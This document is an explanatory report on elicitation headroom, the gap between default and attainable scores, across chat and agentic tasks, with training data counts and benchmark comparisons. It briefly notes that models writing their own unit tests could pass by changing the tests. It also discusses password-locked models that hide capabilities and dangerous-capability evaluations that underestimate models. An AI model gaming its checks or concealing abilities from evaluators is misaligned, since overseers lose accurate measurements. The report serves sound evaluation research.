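# Chat-focused post-training, agentic tasks and the headroom between them

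## What is elicitation headroom, and what changes when a question becomes an agent task?

Companies train large language models to predict text, then train them further to give useful replies. When chat assistants became widely used in 2022, this further training, called post-training, aimed mostly at answering people in conversation. Developers have since used the same kind of model as an agent, which runs commands, reads the results and continues for many steps without human input. Elicitation is the effort to get a model to show what it can do, for instance through better prompts or tools, and elicitation headroom is how much that effort would raise the model's score. One hypothesis is that chat training left models with little headroom on questions and a lot on agentic tasks.

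### How developers make a model

Pretraining comes first and uses most of the data. The model processes trillions of tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and at each position assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training adjusts the model to minimise the cross-entropy, which is the average of −log p, where p is the probability it assigned to the token that followed. A p of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a p of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. This loss rewards accurate predictions of how a document continues, not helpful answers. The result is a base model. The smallest OLMo 2 model, from the Allen Institute for AI, had been trained on about four trillion tokens by this point, according to *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), a study that reran its later training stages.

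Many developers now add midtraining. The term has no standard definition, but *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines it as any phase between pretraining and post-training that is shorter than the first, usually longer than the second, and uses more specialised data. The loss is normally the same cross-entropy as in pretraining. In *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026) trained two of NVIDIA's Nemotron models on whole code repositories, records of code changes and build logs, plus a 10% share of agent trajectories. A trajectory is the full record of one attempt at a task: the model's text, its actions and the environment's replies. The team left the replies out of the loss, so the model saw them as context but wasn't trained to predict them. Including the replies in the loss made results worse after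 the next stage of training.

That next stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example responses. The loss is again cross-entropy, but computed only on the assistant's tokens, which are the answer in a chat record and the reasoning and commands in a trajectory. Preference tuning often follows. It uses pairs of replies and raises the probability of the better reply relative to the worse one.

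*Olmo 3* (2025) follows the usual order, in which reinforcement learning (RL) comes last. The model produces its own attempts, a checker scores them, and training makes the attempts that score above their group's average more likely. In the OLMo 2 rerun, the reward was ten times the checker's score, with a small penalty for drifting from the starting model. RL with a checker rewards the outcome, whereas SFT rewards resemblance to a good trajectory, even where the imitated command would crash.

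Training recipes differ a good deal, even within one company. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a larger model that went through 65 billion tokens of agentic midtraining, two rounds of SFT, two kinds of RL and a final stage of learning from several specialised teacher models. The smaller model got one round of SFT and one kind of RL. But chat and agent training use the same losses. Chat-tuned and agent-tuned models differ in the content of their training examples, and early examples were mostly conversation.

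### One bug in two formats

In the programming language Python, if a function assigns a variable in only one branch of an "if" statement and reads it afterwards, the function crashes whenever that branch does not run. A multiple-choice question can test this directly by giving the model a ten-line function, an input and four possible outcomes. The task ends after one reply, when a grader compares the model's chosen letter with the answer key.

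The same fact lies behind a real bug in SymPy, a Python library for algebra. A function called kernS crashed on the text "(2*x)/(x-1)" because it used the variable kern before assigning it a value. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives this bug as an example of a well-posed agentic task. The agent gets the user's complaint and a copy of the whole library, and has to change the code to fix the problem.

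An invented but plausible run of thirty steps might go like this. The model lists the files, searches for kernS and opens the file that contains it (steps 1 to 4). It writes a short script that triggers the crash, runs it and reads the error (5 to 8). It reads the function in pieces until it finds the branch that assigns kern (9 to 12). Its first edit fails because the text it asked to replace is indented differently from the text in the file, but its second edit succeeds (13 to 16). It reruns the script, which now works (17 and 18). It then runs the library's own tests and one fails, so it temporarily undoes its change, sees the same failure and restores the change (19 to 26). It adds a test for the bug, reviews all its changes and submits (27 to 30). The result then depends on hidden tests, one of which checks that kernS handles the input from the complaint, while others check that whatever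 worked before still works.

Both versions turn on the same knowledge of Python. The second demands several things besides:

- **Valid tool calls.** Each action has to be in the exact syntax that the scaffold can parse. (The scaffold, or harness, is the program around the model that runs its actions and feeds back the results.) A misquoted line at step 13 changes no file at all.
- **Reading tool output.** An error report may run to forty lines of which two matter, and the model has to take it over its own expectation of what the code would do.
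- **Keeping track of state.** The model needs to know which files it has altered, and whether the failing test at step 22 was failing before it touched anything.
- **Deciding when to stop.** A chat reply ends by itself. An agent can submit too early, with its fix unchecked, or go on polishing until it runs out of its token budget, the number of tokens it may use on one task. And a habit that serves well in chat, explaining the fix and leaving the user to apply it, scores zero here.

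Small error rates compound over a run like this. If any wrong step ruins the attempt and each step goes right 98% of the time, a thirty-step run succeeds with probability 0.98³⁰, or about 55%. At 99.5% per step, it succeeds 86% of the time. Real agents notice and repair many of their errors, as the one above did with its indentation, so the effect is smaller in practice. But the arithmetic shows how a model could know everything needed to fix a bug and still fail half the time, and how a little practice in the format might improve its results considerably. Format mismatch is the difference between the kinds of interaction in a model's post-training and the kind a task demands. It is one candidate explanation for weak agentic scores, and lack of ability is another.

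### Three benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified has 500 bug reports like the SymPy one. Professional developers screened them for clear descriptions and fair tests. Terminal-Bench gives an agent a command line and a job such as compiling code or configuring a system, and a test suite checks the result. Version 2.0 has 89 tasks (*On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities*, 2026). GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions. On its hardest 198, the Diamond set, experts with PhDs score 65%, while skilled non-experts score 34% even with web access.

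All three benchmarks are now dated. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) says the company stopped reporting that score because engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 hard problems they audited, and because every frontier model tested could reproduce some of the original fixes or problem texts from memory. The best score in Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* is 96.3%, and Vals AI (*GPQA Diamond*) no longer runs the test on new models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 solves 83.8% of Terminal-Bench 2.1 but only 33.8% of the harder version 3.0, where a single attempt can take hundreds of steps. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* page has already moved to version 4.0.

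### Defining headroom

Write D for the default score, which a model gets with an ordinary prompt, a standard scaffold and a normal token budget. Write A(e) for the best score that an amount of effort e can reach. Then headroom at that level of effort is

H(e) = A(e) − D

Both terms on the right depend on the scaffold as well as the model. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 solved 2.7% of SWE-bench Lite, an easier subset of the original benchmark, with an early scaffold that only retrieved relevant files, and 28.3% with a later one called CodeR. The headroom is 25.6 points if the default is the early scaffold and the effort is a switch to the best public one, but none of those points remain if the default is CodeR. Starace (2026) argues more generally in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* that published scores conflate what a model can do with what its scaffold lets it do. Across three scaffolds on a test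 of general assistant tasks, the choice of scaffold alone changed one model's accuracy by as much as 28 points.

The benchmark also limits headroom. Scores can't exceed 100%, so Fable 5 can have at most 16 points of headroom on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and at most 66 on version 3.0. Small headroom on an old test may only mean that the model already scores close to the maximum.

Safety researchers usually speak of an "elicitation gap", an idea that *Frontier Lag* (2026) traces to the evaluation groups Apollo Research and METR and to the UK's AI Security Institute. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says evaluators should look for the score a model could reach with the prompting, fine-tuning and extra computing that a motivated bad actor would use. It also notes that some further improvement is always possible, so there is no clear limit on how much effort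 should count. In practice, evaluators should therefore state how much effort they made each time.

Fine-tuning is hard to classify because it can reveal an existing ability or create a new one. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) describes an experiment that separates the two. The researchers trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password, then fine-tuned them without the password and measured how much of the performance returned. The models already had the ability, so any performance that returned was elicited. The paper distinguishes this from very large fine-tuning runs, which teach new capabilities.

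We don't know in advance what hidden abilities an ordinary model has, so we use the size of the training run as a rough guide. A few hundred trajectories can show a model how to write a tool call and when to submit, but they can teach it little new about Python. If they produce a big jump, most of the ability was probably already there. We can't infer this from Singhal and colleagues' midtraining, which used 500 billion tokens on the smaller model, about 50 billion of them from agent trajectories. Between these sizes is a wide range where the inference is uncertain. The source of the examples also matters, since trajectories from a much stronger model may pass on some of that model's skill.

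### What happens to headroom when developers train for agents

The default score can rise without headroom shrinking, as the invented figures below illustrate. Every row assumes the same effort, say two weeks of work on the scaffold and 500 example trajectories.

| | Default score | Attainable score | Headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the developer's agent training | 20 | 45 | 25 |
| After, if the attainable score barely moves | 40 | 50 | 10 |
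| After, if it rises as much as the default | 40 | 65 | 25 |
| After, if it rises more than the default | 40 | 75 | 35 |

The default score doubles in both cases. Headroom shrinks to 10 when the developer has already done most of the elicitation work that an outside evaluator would otherwise have done. It grows to 35 when training has added something that the default setup leaves unused, such as an ability to work productively for far longer than the standard token budget allows. Leaderboards mostly record default scores, so to distinguish these cases, someone has to do the elicitation work on both the old model and the new one.

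One cheap form of effort is to try again. The measure called pass@k is the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, estimate it by making n attempts at a task, with n at least as large as k, and counting the c successes:

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k attempts out of n, and C(n−c, k) is the number of ways to pick k that all failed. With 10 attempts, 3 successes and k = 5, the fraction is 21/252, so pass@5 is 0.917. The more obvious calculation, one minus the observed failure rate to the fifth power, gives 1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.832, but it underestimates pass@5 on average.

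A high pass@k is weaker evidence of headroom than it looks, because a successful attempt is only useful if someone can pick it out. Chen and colleagues tested Codex-S, an early OpenAI code model, on 164 short programming problems. It solved 37.7% of them in one attempt. With 100 attempts per problem and the unit tests used to pick the winner, it solved 77.5%. When they instead picked the attempt to which the model gave the highest average probability, without using the tests, it solved 44.5%. A user without the tests could therefore get about 7 of the 40 percentage points of apparent improvement with that method.

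When training improves a model, these gaps need not all move in the same direction. Singhal and colleagues found that after the 500-billion-token midtraining and identical SFT, the gap between pass@1 and pass@3 on SWE-bench Multilingual, a version with more programming languages, narrowed from 16.5 to 14.2 points. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the gap between pass@1 and pass@8 widened slightly, from 21.2 to 22.5. Changes this small could be noise. But both scores rose on both benchmarks, and in that situation a default score alone is misleading.

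### The hypothesis, and why safety evaluators care about it

The hypothesis joins two claims about the models that developers post-trained mainly for chat:

1. On question answering, the default score was already close to what further elicitation could reach.
2. On agentic tasks, the default score was far below what modest further effort could reach.

Either claim could be true without the other. The second depends heavily on the word "modest". If it took hundreds of billions of tokens to raise agentic scores, that would count against the claim, however much the scores rose.

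When testing models for dangerous capabilities, underestimating a model is a more serious mistake than overestimating it. A developer may argue that a model is safe to release because it cannot do serious harm. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) sets out such an argument for cyberattacks, and the argument depends on adequate elicitation. Fine-tuning helps support the argument but is not enough to establish it, because the example solutions may suit the model poorly or the model may not generalize from them to new tasks. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) goes further and argues that evaluations cannot establish an upper bound on capability at all. It gives the example of GPT-4 Turbo, which at first exploited 5% of the buffer overflows (a common kind of memory bug) in a security benchmark. With a new scaffold, Project Naptime, the same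 model exploited 71% in one attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly.

An error of that size would matter less on a science quiz than on a test of whether a model can break into a network or run for days without human control. Those tasks take many steps and require tools, so if the second claim is right, default scores fall furthest short on the tasks these evaluators most need to measure.

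## How much agent data did early instruction-tuning sets contain?

If chat-era models did badly on agentic tasks for lack of practice, their post-training data should have contained few such tasks. This is mostly true of the training sets that developers described publicly between 2021 and 2024. Few had a category for tools, and in the one large mix that did, the category also covered reasoning. Developers have added far more agent data from 2024 onwards.

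### What the sets contained

The largest early sets were collections of language tasks, not conversations. Researchers took existing datasets, such as reviews to classify or passages to answer questions about, and added written instructions. *Super-NaturalInstructions* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) contains 1,616 tasks of this kind and about 5 million examples, each pairing an input text with a list of acceptable outputs. *The Flan Collection* (Longpre, Hou and colleagues, 2023), from Google, merged that set with earlier ones and added some dialogue and program-writing data, for a total of 1,836 tasks and 15 million examples. The paper doesn't report the average number of turns or the share of examples that involve tools.

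OpenAI built InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, starting from prompts its customers had typed. The model learned from about 13,000 prompts with example answers written by contractors, then from rankings of its own replies. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) sorted the prompts behind those rankings into ten categories. Requests to generate text, such as an advert or a story, made up 45.6%, open questions 12.4%, brainstorming 11.2% and chat 8.4%. The rest were rewriting, summarising, classifying, extracting facts, answering questions about a supplied text, and "other" (3.5%). None of the categories was for tool use. One example prompt under "other" is a request to look up "cowboy" on Google and give the results, which InstructGPT could not do.

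The sets of 2023 were closer to today's idea of a chat assistant. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a model on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and replies, and compared it with one trained on the 52,000 examples of Alpaca, a set that Stanford researchers had generated with an OpenAI model. In *OpenAssistant Conversations*, Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023) recruited over 13,500 volunteers to write both sides of conversations. The project's guidelines told volunteers not to supply information that the assistant couldn't access, such as the current weather, which an agent would look up.

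Meta published more detail than most companies. *Llama 2* (2023) describes 27,540 written demonstrations and 1.4 million comparisons between two replies, with no annotation for tool use. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) broke down the fine-tuning mix by category.

| Set | Examples | Turns | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super-NaturalInstructions, 2022 | 5 million | One input, one output | No share given |
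| InstructGPT, 2022 | About 13,000 demonstrations; 33,000 prompts with ranked replies; 31,000 prompts for RL | One reply per prompt | No category for it |
| Flan Collection, 2023 | 15 million | No average given | No share given |
| Alpaca, 2023 | 52,000 | One instruction, one reply | No category for it |
| OpenAssistant, 2023 | 161,443 messages; 10,968 complete conversation trees | Maximum depth of 5 in the published settings | No share given |
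| LIMA, 2023 | 1,000 | One prompt, one reply | None among its listed sources |
| Llama 2 Chat, 2023 | 27,540 demonstrations; 1,418,091 comparisons | 3.9 on average in the comparisons | Never annotated |
| Llama 3, 2024 | No total given for the mix | 4.7 on average | 21.19% for "reasoning and tools" together |

The Llama 3 figure includes reasoning problems, so the share of examples that used tools could be much smaller. The examples were also short, averaging 3.1 turns and 662 tokens, whereas a single long error report can run to several hundred tokens. In the comparison data, the category's share was lower, at 5.89%, and its examples averaged 1.6 turns.

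Some of Meta's coding data came closer to agent work. The company generated about a million dialogues in which Llama 3 wrote a program, automatic checks and unit tests ran on it, and the model revised the program if anything failed. Meta kept only the dialogues that ended with every check passed. About 20% of solutions were wrong at first and then corrected. If that rate holds for the dialogues Meta kept, about 200,000 of them showed the model revising a program in response to an error. But the problems were self-contained, so the model didn't have to search an unfamiliar library or preserve existing behaviour. Examples in the coding category averaged only 2.7 turns. By mid-2024, at least one big open model had been trained on plenty of feedback from running code, but mostly in short exchanges.

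### Why multi-step tool data was scarce

The web contains many answers but few records of how people reached them. Zhou and colleagues took 750 of their 1,000 examples from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short fiction. A good forum answer gives the command that works but rarely includes the commands that failed or their output. Even the public history of a software project mostly records the changes and leaves out what the programmer saw while testing them. For this reason, Singhal and colleagues, who found almost no agent interactions in typical pretraining data, had to add separate build logs.

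Developers short of chat data could have a model write more, as the Alpaca team did. Trajectories are harder to generate this way. A model can write a question and a plausible answer without outside help, but a trajectory also includes the computer's replies, so someone has to run the commands. If the model makes up the replies instead, some will be wrong, and the next model will learn to expect output that real programs don't produce.

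Running agentic tasks requires an environment. Contributors to *Super-NaturalInstructions* could submit a task as a text file, and a reviewer could check it by reading. A task like the SymPy bug needs a working copy of the right version of the library and its dependencies, and a way to restore the original state after each attempt. It also needs tests that distinguish a real fix from a superficial one. Meta avoided most of this work in its coding dialogues by using small problems and having the model write the tests. That made a million examples feasible, but it also made them less realistic, since the model could pass by changing its tests to suit its code.

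Context windows were short as well. If each step of a thirty-step run takes 100 tokens for the model's reasoning and command and 300 for the computer's reply, the full run takes 12,000 tokens. Zhou and colleagues cut off training texts at 2,048 tokens, enough for about five such steps, and Meta fine-tuned Llama 2 on sequences of 4,096, enough for about ten. A developer could have trained on fragments, but a model can't learn from a fragment that stops at step ten how the early choices turned out, or when to submit. The problem began in pretraining. Singhal and colleagues note that developers usually train on sequences of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens at that stage and extend the window only near the end, while whole repositories and long commit histories can take hundreds of thousands.

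The cost of human work was another constraint. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, and half of the demonstrations they wrote for their own prompts were 18 tokens or shorter. Demonstrating a thirty-step software repair would take a programmer perhaps an hour on a prepared machine. Zhou and colleagues found even single replies laborious to write and hard to produce in bulk. Meta stopped collecting demonstrations for Llama 2 partly because a check of 180 examples showed that the model's own replies were often as good as the annotators'. It moved the effort to comparisons, where a person only has to choose the better of two replies.

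That choice made it cheaper to train for conversation, but the comparisons covered one reply at a time. To train InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues first built a reward model, which takes a prompt x and a reply y and returns a score r(x, y). The contractors ranked between four and nine replies to each prompt, giving 6 to 36 pairs. For each pair with a preferred reply y₁ and a rejected reply y₂, the loss was

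−log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the difference in scores into a probability. If the preferred reply scores 2 points higher, the loss is 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13. Training therefore pushes the scores towards the contractors' order.

RL then used those scores as its reward. The researchers called the set-up a "bandit environment", meaning that each episode consisted of one prompt, one reply and one reward. It couldn't reward a choice at step 4 for making a repair possible at step 16. Longer conversations didn't solve this by themselves. For Llama 3, Meta's annotators held conversations of several turns but compared the replies at each turn, and Meta then split every conversation into separate examples. A person can judge a paragraph of advice on sight, but often can't tell until much later whether an agent was right to open a file.

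Developers also had little reason to collect data for skills they weren't measuring. As late as November 2024, *Tulu 3*, an open post-training project from the Allen Institute for AI, named the skills tested by MATH, GSM8K and IFEval as core capabilities on which earlier open models lagged. MATH and GSM8K are sets of maths problems, and IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions exactly. A model can complete each task in these benchmarks in one reply.

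### Early datasets for tool use

OpenAI's WebGPT, from December 2021, was an early exception. It answered questions using a text-based browser, and it learned from multi-step demonstrations in which people searched, followed links and collected quotations before writing an answer. But the comparisons that OpenAI released covered the finished answers. *Llama 2* lists 13,333 of them among the public preference data, with an average of one turn and 237 tokens, so a developer who reused them got almost none of the browsing.

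Mind2Web, from 2023, also contained multi-step tasks. It consisted of recordings of people's clicks and typing as they completed more than 2,000 tasks on real websites. A model could learn from these recordings which element to click next, but it couldn't learn from its own mistakes because the recordings didn't include the pages that a different click would have opened.

ToolLLM, also from 2023, had ChatGPT solve tasks by calling online services. The resulting dataset, ToolBench, includes sequences of calls and the services' replies, so it can teach a model to use one result to choose the next call. *Agent-FLAN* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used Mind2Web and ToolBench to train Llama 2 models, following other early agent-tuning projects such as AgentTuning and FireAct.

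Two better-known projects of 2023 taught models to make single tool calls. Meta's Toolformer inserted calls to tools such as a calculator into ordinary text and kept the ones that helped the model predict what came next. *Llama 2* points out that this method used only one tool per example and wouldn't extend to a sequence of them. Gorilla trained a model to turn a request into a correct call to a machine-learning library. That addresses valid syntax, but the task ends once the model has written the call, so the model never has to deal with an unexpected result.

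OpenAI's function calling, released in June 2023, is harder to classify. A developer describes the available functions, and the model can reply with a function's name and arguments in a structured format. The developer's program runs the function and can send back the result, after which the model may ask for another. OpenAI thus trained models to make single calls, but programmers could combine these calls to build a multi-step agent. OpenAI didn't publish how many training examples it used or how many calls each contained.

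### Does scarcity imply a format mismatch?

Wang and colleagues complained in 2022 that companies released little of their supervised data, and *Tulu 3* made a similar complaint in 2024. The count is incomplete because we have reasonable figures for InstructGPT and several open models, but none for GPT-4, whose score on SWE-bench Lite depended heavily on the scaffold. Function calling shows that OpenAI was training GPT-4 on some kind of tool use by mid-2023, but the number of examples could have been a few thousand or a few million.

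Even a reliable low count would establish only that the models had little practice. We would still need experiments to show that lack of practice in a format lowers scores. Longpre and colleagues provide some experimental evidence, though not for agents. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model with and without few-shot prompts, which include worked examples, and tested both versions on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects.

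| Training data | MMLU score without worked examples | MMLU score with worked examples |
|---|---|---|
| Full mix | 50.3 | 52.4 |
| No few-shot prompts | 47.3 | 38.7 |

Without practice on few-shot prompts, the model scored 13.7 points lower when the test included worked examples, but only 3 points lower on the same questions without them. Missing subject knowledge can't explain that difference, so this is a clear case of format mismatch. However, the model was small by today's standards, and the change in format was far simpler than going from a question to a thirty-step task.

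The millions of examples in the table are a poor guide to how well a model was prepared for any particular use. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from FLAN, the forerunner of the Flan Collection, and compared it with a version trained on about 13,000 of their own demonstrations. The FLAN version did slightly worse on customers' prompts. The researchers thought this was because classification and question answering, which are easy to grade automatically, made up only about 18% of what customers wanted.

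The LIMA experiment suggests that a small amount of data can fix a mismatch between training and use. The model was first fine-tuned only on single prompts and replies, and in 6 of 10 test conversations it failed to follow the user within three exchanges. Zhou and colleagues then retrained it with 30 conversations added to the original 1,000 examples. The share of excellent replies rose from 45.2% to 76.1%, and failures fell from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46. They took this as support for their Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, while later training teaches it which format to use.

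That is close to the reasoning behind the headroom hypothesis, and the result shows that a scarcity of fine-tuning examples can hide a model's ability. But the result rests on only ten conversations, and conversation is an easy case because the model had seen many examples of people responding to one another in forums, novels and interviews. It had probably seen very few complete records of someone debugging a program, so 30 trajectories might not improve its agentic performance as much as 30 dialogues improved its chat.

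The result also makes low counts harder to interpret. If a few dozen examples can correct a mismatch, a developer could have removed most of the problem with agent data that made up only a small share of a large mix. One percent of a million examples, for instance, is 10,000.

There is also some evidence that chat training carries over to tool use without any tool-use examples. Meta never annotated tool use for Llama 2 Chat, but showed that the model could plan a sequence of tool calls from a description of the tools. With a calculator, the model also scored between 67.1 and 82.4 on three sets of arithmetic word problems. Toolformer had scored between 29.4 and 44.0 on the same sets, though I would not put much weight on that comparison.

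Meta gave no score for Llama 2 Chat without the calculator, so the figures don't show how much the tool contributed. Toolformer also started from a smaller, older model, and such word problems need only one or two tool calls. InstructGPT's training carried over more broadly. It could often follow instructions about code, and sometimes instructions in other languages, although both were very rare in its fine-tuning data.

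Chat habits can also carry over to agentic tasks. When Zhou and colleagues asked LIMA to order a large pizza from Domino's, it replied with a placeholder for a link, instructions for using the website and a note that it couldn't place the order itself. That reply was sensible for a model with no tools, but it would be a failure from an agent with a browser and permission to pay, even though the instructions describe roughly the steps the agent should have taken.

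Finally, weak agentic scores may partly come from pretraining. Chen and colleagues argue in *Agent-FLAN* that formats such as alternating thoughts, actions and observations are far from the natural conversation that models know, which fits the mismatch explanation. But they also suggest that the smallest Llama 2 model did badly on tool tests because its pretraining data lacked agent material. In that case, the model lacked some of the ability before post-training, and agent examples would have had to teach it. Both explanations predict few agent examples and low scores, but they differ on how much training it should take to raise those scores.

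## Are chat-tuned models already near their ceiling on knowledge questions?

Comparing a base model with its own chat-tuned version can test the first half of the headroom hypothesis. Both draw on the same pretraining, but the base model is prompted with worked examples, while the chat-tuned model is given the question directly. If their scores are about the same, the model may be close to its limit, although both methods could miss the same hidden knowledge. The result differs between recall questions, which ask for a single fact, such as where a band first played, and reasoning questions, which require several steps to get from what the model knows to the answer.

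### Base models and their chat versions

The scores for the first three models come from *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), and those for Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 come from *GLM-4.5* (2025). The table also draws on *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question, and MMLU-Redux is MMLU with corrected labels. SimpleQA questions have short factual answers and are not multiple choice. For Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4, the post-trained scores come from the mode that answers without long reasoning.

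| Model | Benchmark | Base | Post-trained | Change | Settings (base / post-trained) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B, 2024 | MMLU | 85.0 | 85.3 | +0.3 | 5 examples / simple-evals prompt |
| | MMLU-Pro | 58.3 | 71.6 | +13.3 | 5 examples / dataset's default prompt |
| Llama 3.1 405B, 2024 | MMLU | 84.4 | 88.6 | +4.2 | 5 examples / simple-evals prompt |
| | MMLU-Pro | 52.8 | 73.3 | +20.5 | 5 examples / dataset's default prompt |
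| DeepSeek-V3, 2024 | MMLU | 87.1 | 88.5 | +1.4 | 5 examples / simple-evals prompt |
| | MMLU-Pro | 64.4 | 75.9 | +11.5 | 5 examples / dataset's default prompt |
| Kimi K2, 2025 | MMLU | 87.8 | 89.5 | +1.7 | Exact match for both |
| | SimpleQA | 35.3 | 31.0 | −4.3 | Exact match / graded correct |
| GLM-4.5, 2025 | MMLU | 86.1 | 90.0 | +3.9 | Exact match for both |
| | SimpleQA | 30.0 | 26.4 | −3.6 | Exact match / graded correct |
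| Qwen3 235B, 2025 | MMLU-Redux | 87.4 | 89.2 | +1.8 | 5 examples / chat prompt |
| | GPQA | 47.5 | 62.9 | +15.4 | 5 examples with reasoning / chat prompt, mean of 10 answers |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 2026 | MMLU-Pro | 73.5 | 82.9 | +9.4 | 5 examples / chat prompt |
| | SimpleQA-Verified | 55.2 | 45.0 | −10.2 | 25 examples / chat prompt |

Post-training added at most about 4 points on MMLU and its corrected version, and scores fell on SimpleQA. But scores rose by 9 to 21 points on MMLU-Pro and GPQA, where more of the questions require reasoning.

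Small differences between these scores mean little, because the test settings differ. On MMLU-Pro with five examples, the Qwen team got 59.8 for the DeepSeek-V3 base model, while DeepSeek got 64.4. Qwen also labels its base test "GPQA" and its later one "GPQA-Diamond", so the questions may not be the same. The newer models also aren't purely chat-tuned. GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek-V4, for instance, went through RL on reasoning and agentic tasks as well.

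### Why a few worked examples get most of the recall

Because a base model continues documents, after a bare question it may write another question, as on an exam paper, or a forum reply complaining about the first one. If the prompt opens with five questions and their answers, the likeliest continuation is an answer. For short factual questions, the score is then roughly a product:

P(correct) = P(answers) × P(correct | answers)

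Suppose, with invented numbers, that a base model answers 40% of bare questions and gets 60% of those answers right, for a score of 24%. If worked examples raise the answer rate to 98%, the score rises to 59%, even though the examples contain none of the facts in the test. Chat training also mainly raises the answer rate. If that rate is already 98%, raising it to 100% would add only about one more point.

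The idea that chat-tuned models are already near their ceiling on knowledge questions is an application of Zhou and colleagues' superficial alignment hypothesis. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) measures how much information it takes to adapt a pretrained model to a task. Given access to the weights of models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, programs as small as 151 kilobytes achieved strong performance on some of the tasks tested. The tasks were maths, translation and instruction following, so the results support the idea only indirectly for factual recall.

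*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) found a limit to the idea, because a base model given only the superficial part of alignment still trailed the fully aligned model on the GSM maths problems and on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions. The maths result fits the table, where post-training also adds most on multi-step questions.

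The drops in SimpleQA scores may also come from the first factor. A chat-tuned model can say that it doesn't know, which is often better behaviour but earns no credit. The scoring method probably doesn't explain the drops, because the developers scored the base models by exact match, which is usually stricter. Not every model's score dropped, however. *GLM-4.5* lists DeepSeek-V3 at 26.6 as a base model and 27.7 in its March 2025 chat version.

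Whatever the cause, a fall after post-training means that the model's default score is below what its pretraining can support. On SimpleQA-Verified, the DeepSeek-V4-Pro base model scored 55.2 with 25 worked examples. The post-trained model scored 45.0 in quick mode and 57.9 with maximum reasoning, or 13 points of apparent headroom. The smaller DeepSeek-V4-Flash went from 30.1 as a base model to 23.1 in quick mode and 34.1 with maximum reasoning. In both cases, much of the gain from reasoning only made up for the earlier fall.

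### Facts that models store but can't recall

Two Google-led studies tested whether models hold facts that they fail to produce. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models ten questions about each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To see whether a model had stored a fact, they showed it the original article text up to the missing answer and asked it either to continue the text or to answer a question about it. They counted the fact as stored if the model was right more than half the time on either task. They counted the model as knowing the fact only if it also passed four other questions without the article, two of them reversed. For example, a direct question might be where Oasis played their first gig, and the reverse would be which band played its first gig at that club.

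GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts, but without reasoning first they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them. Reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that reasoning-trained models had stored but couldn't recall directly. It recovered far fewer of the facts they hadn't stored, which suggests it mostly helped the models find stored knowledge rather than deduce or guess the answer.

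The gap partly comes from the definitions, since a model has to pass only one test to count as having stored a fact but four to count as knowing it. The article text, typically about 100 words, may also make some answers easier to guess. The results for separate question types are a better guide to ordinary test scores. Among the facts it had stored, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% on direct questions and 74% on reverse ones. Just turning on the reasoning setting added 12 and 19 points, respectively, so there is still headroom on simple questions.

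Obscure facts were harder to recall. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited fifth of the articles, close to the 99.5% for the most-visited fifth. But it could directly recall only 63.3% of the obscure facts it had stored, compared with 84.6% of the popular ones.

Calderon and colleagues also found that reverse questions were no harder than direct ones when both were multiple choice. The models could recognise answers they couldn't produce. MMLU also puts the correct answer in the prompt, which helps explain why chat-tuned models look so well elicited on it.

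*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) examines why reasoning helps models answer questions that don't require working anything out. The study used models whose reasoning can be switched on and off, and sampled up to 100 answers to each question. Reasoning raised pass@k for every model and dataset, and in some cases nearly doubled it. About 90% of the SimpleQA-Verified questions need only one step, and the study found no evidence that reasoning helped more on the more complex ones.

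Part of the benefit of reasoning came from having more tokens to compute with. When Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning was replaced with the phrase "Let me think", repeated to the same length, its accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified was still 26.2%, compared with 20.6% without reasoning. Using the phrase only once helped less, so the gain wasn't just from being in reasoning mode. But accuracy fell when the filler got very long, and no amount of it matched real reasoning.

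The rest came from related facts that the model wrote down while reasoning. When the researchers extracted those facts, removed any that gave away the answer and gave the model the remaining list with reasoning switched off, it recovered most of the pass@k gain. But when the model invented facts in its reasoning, its final answer was more likely to be wrong. More capable models gained relatively less from reasoning, so this kind of headroom may be shrinking.

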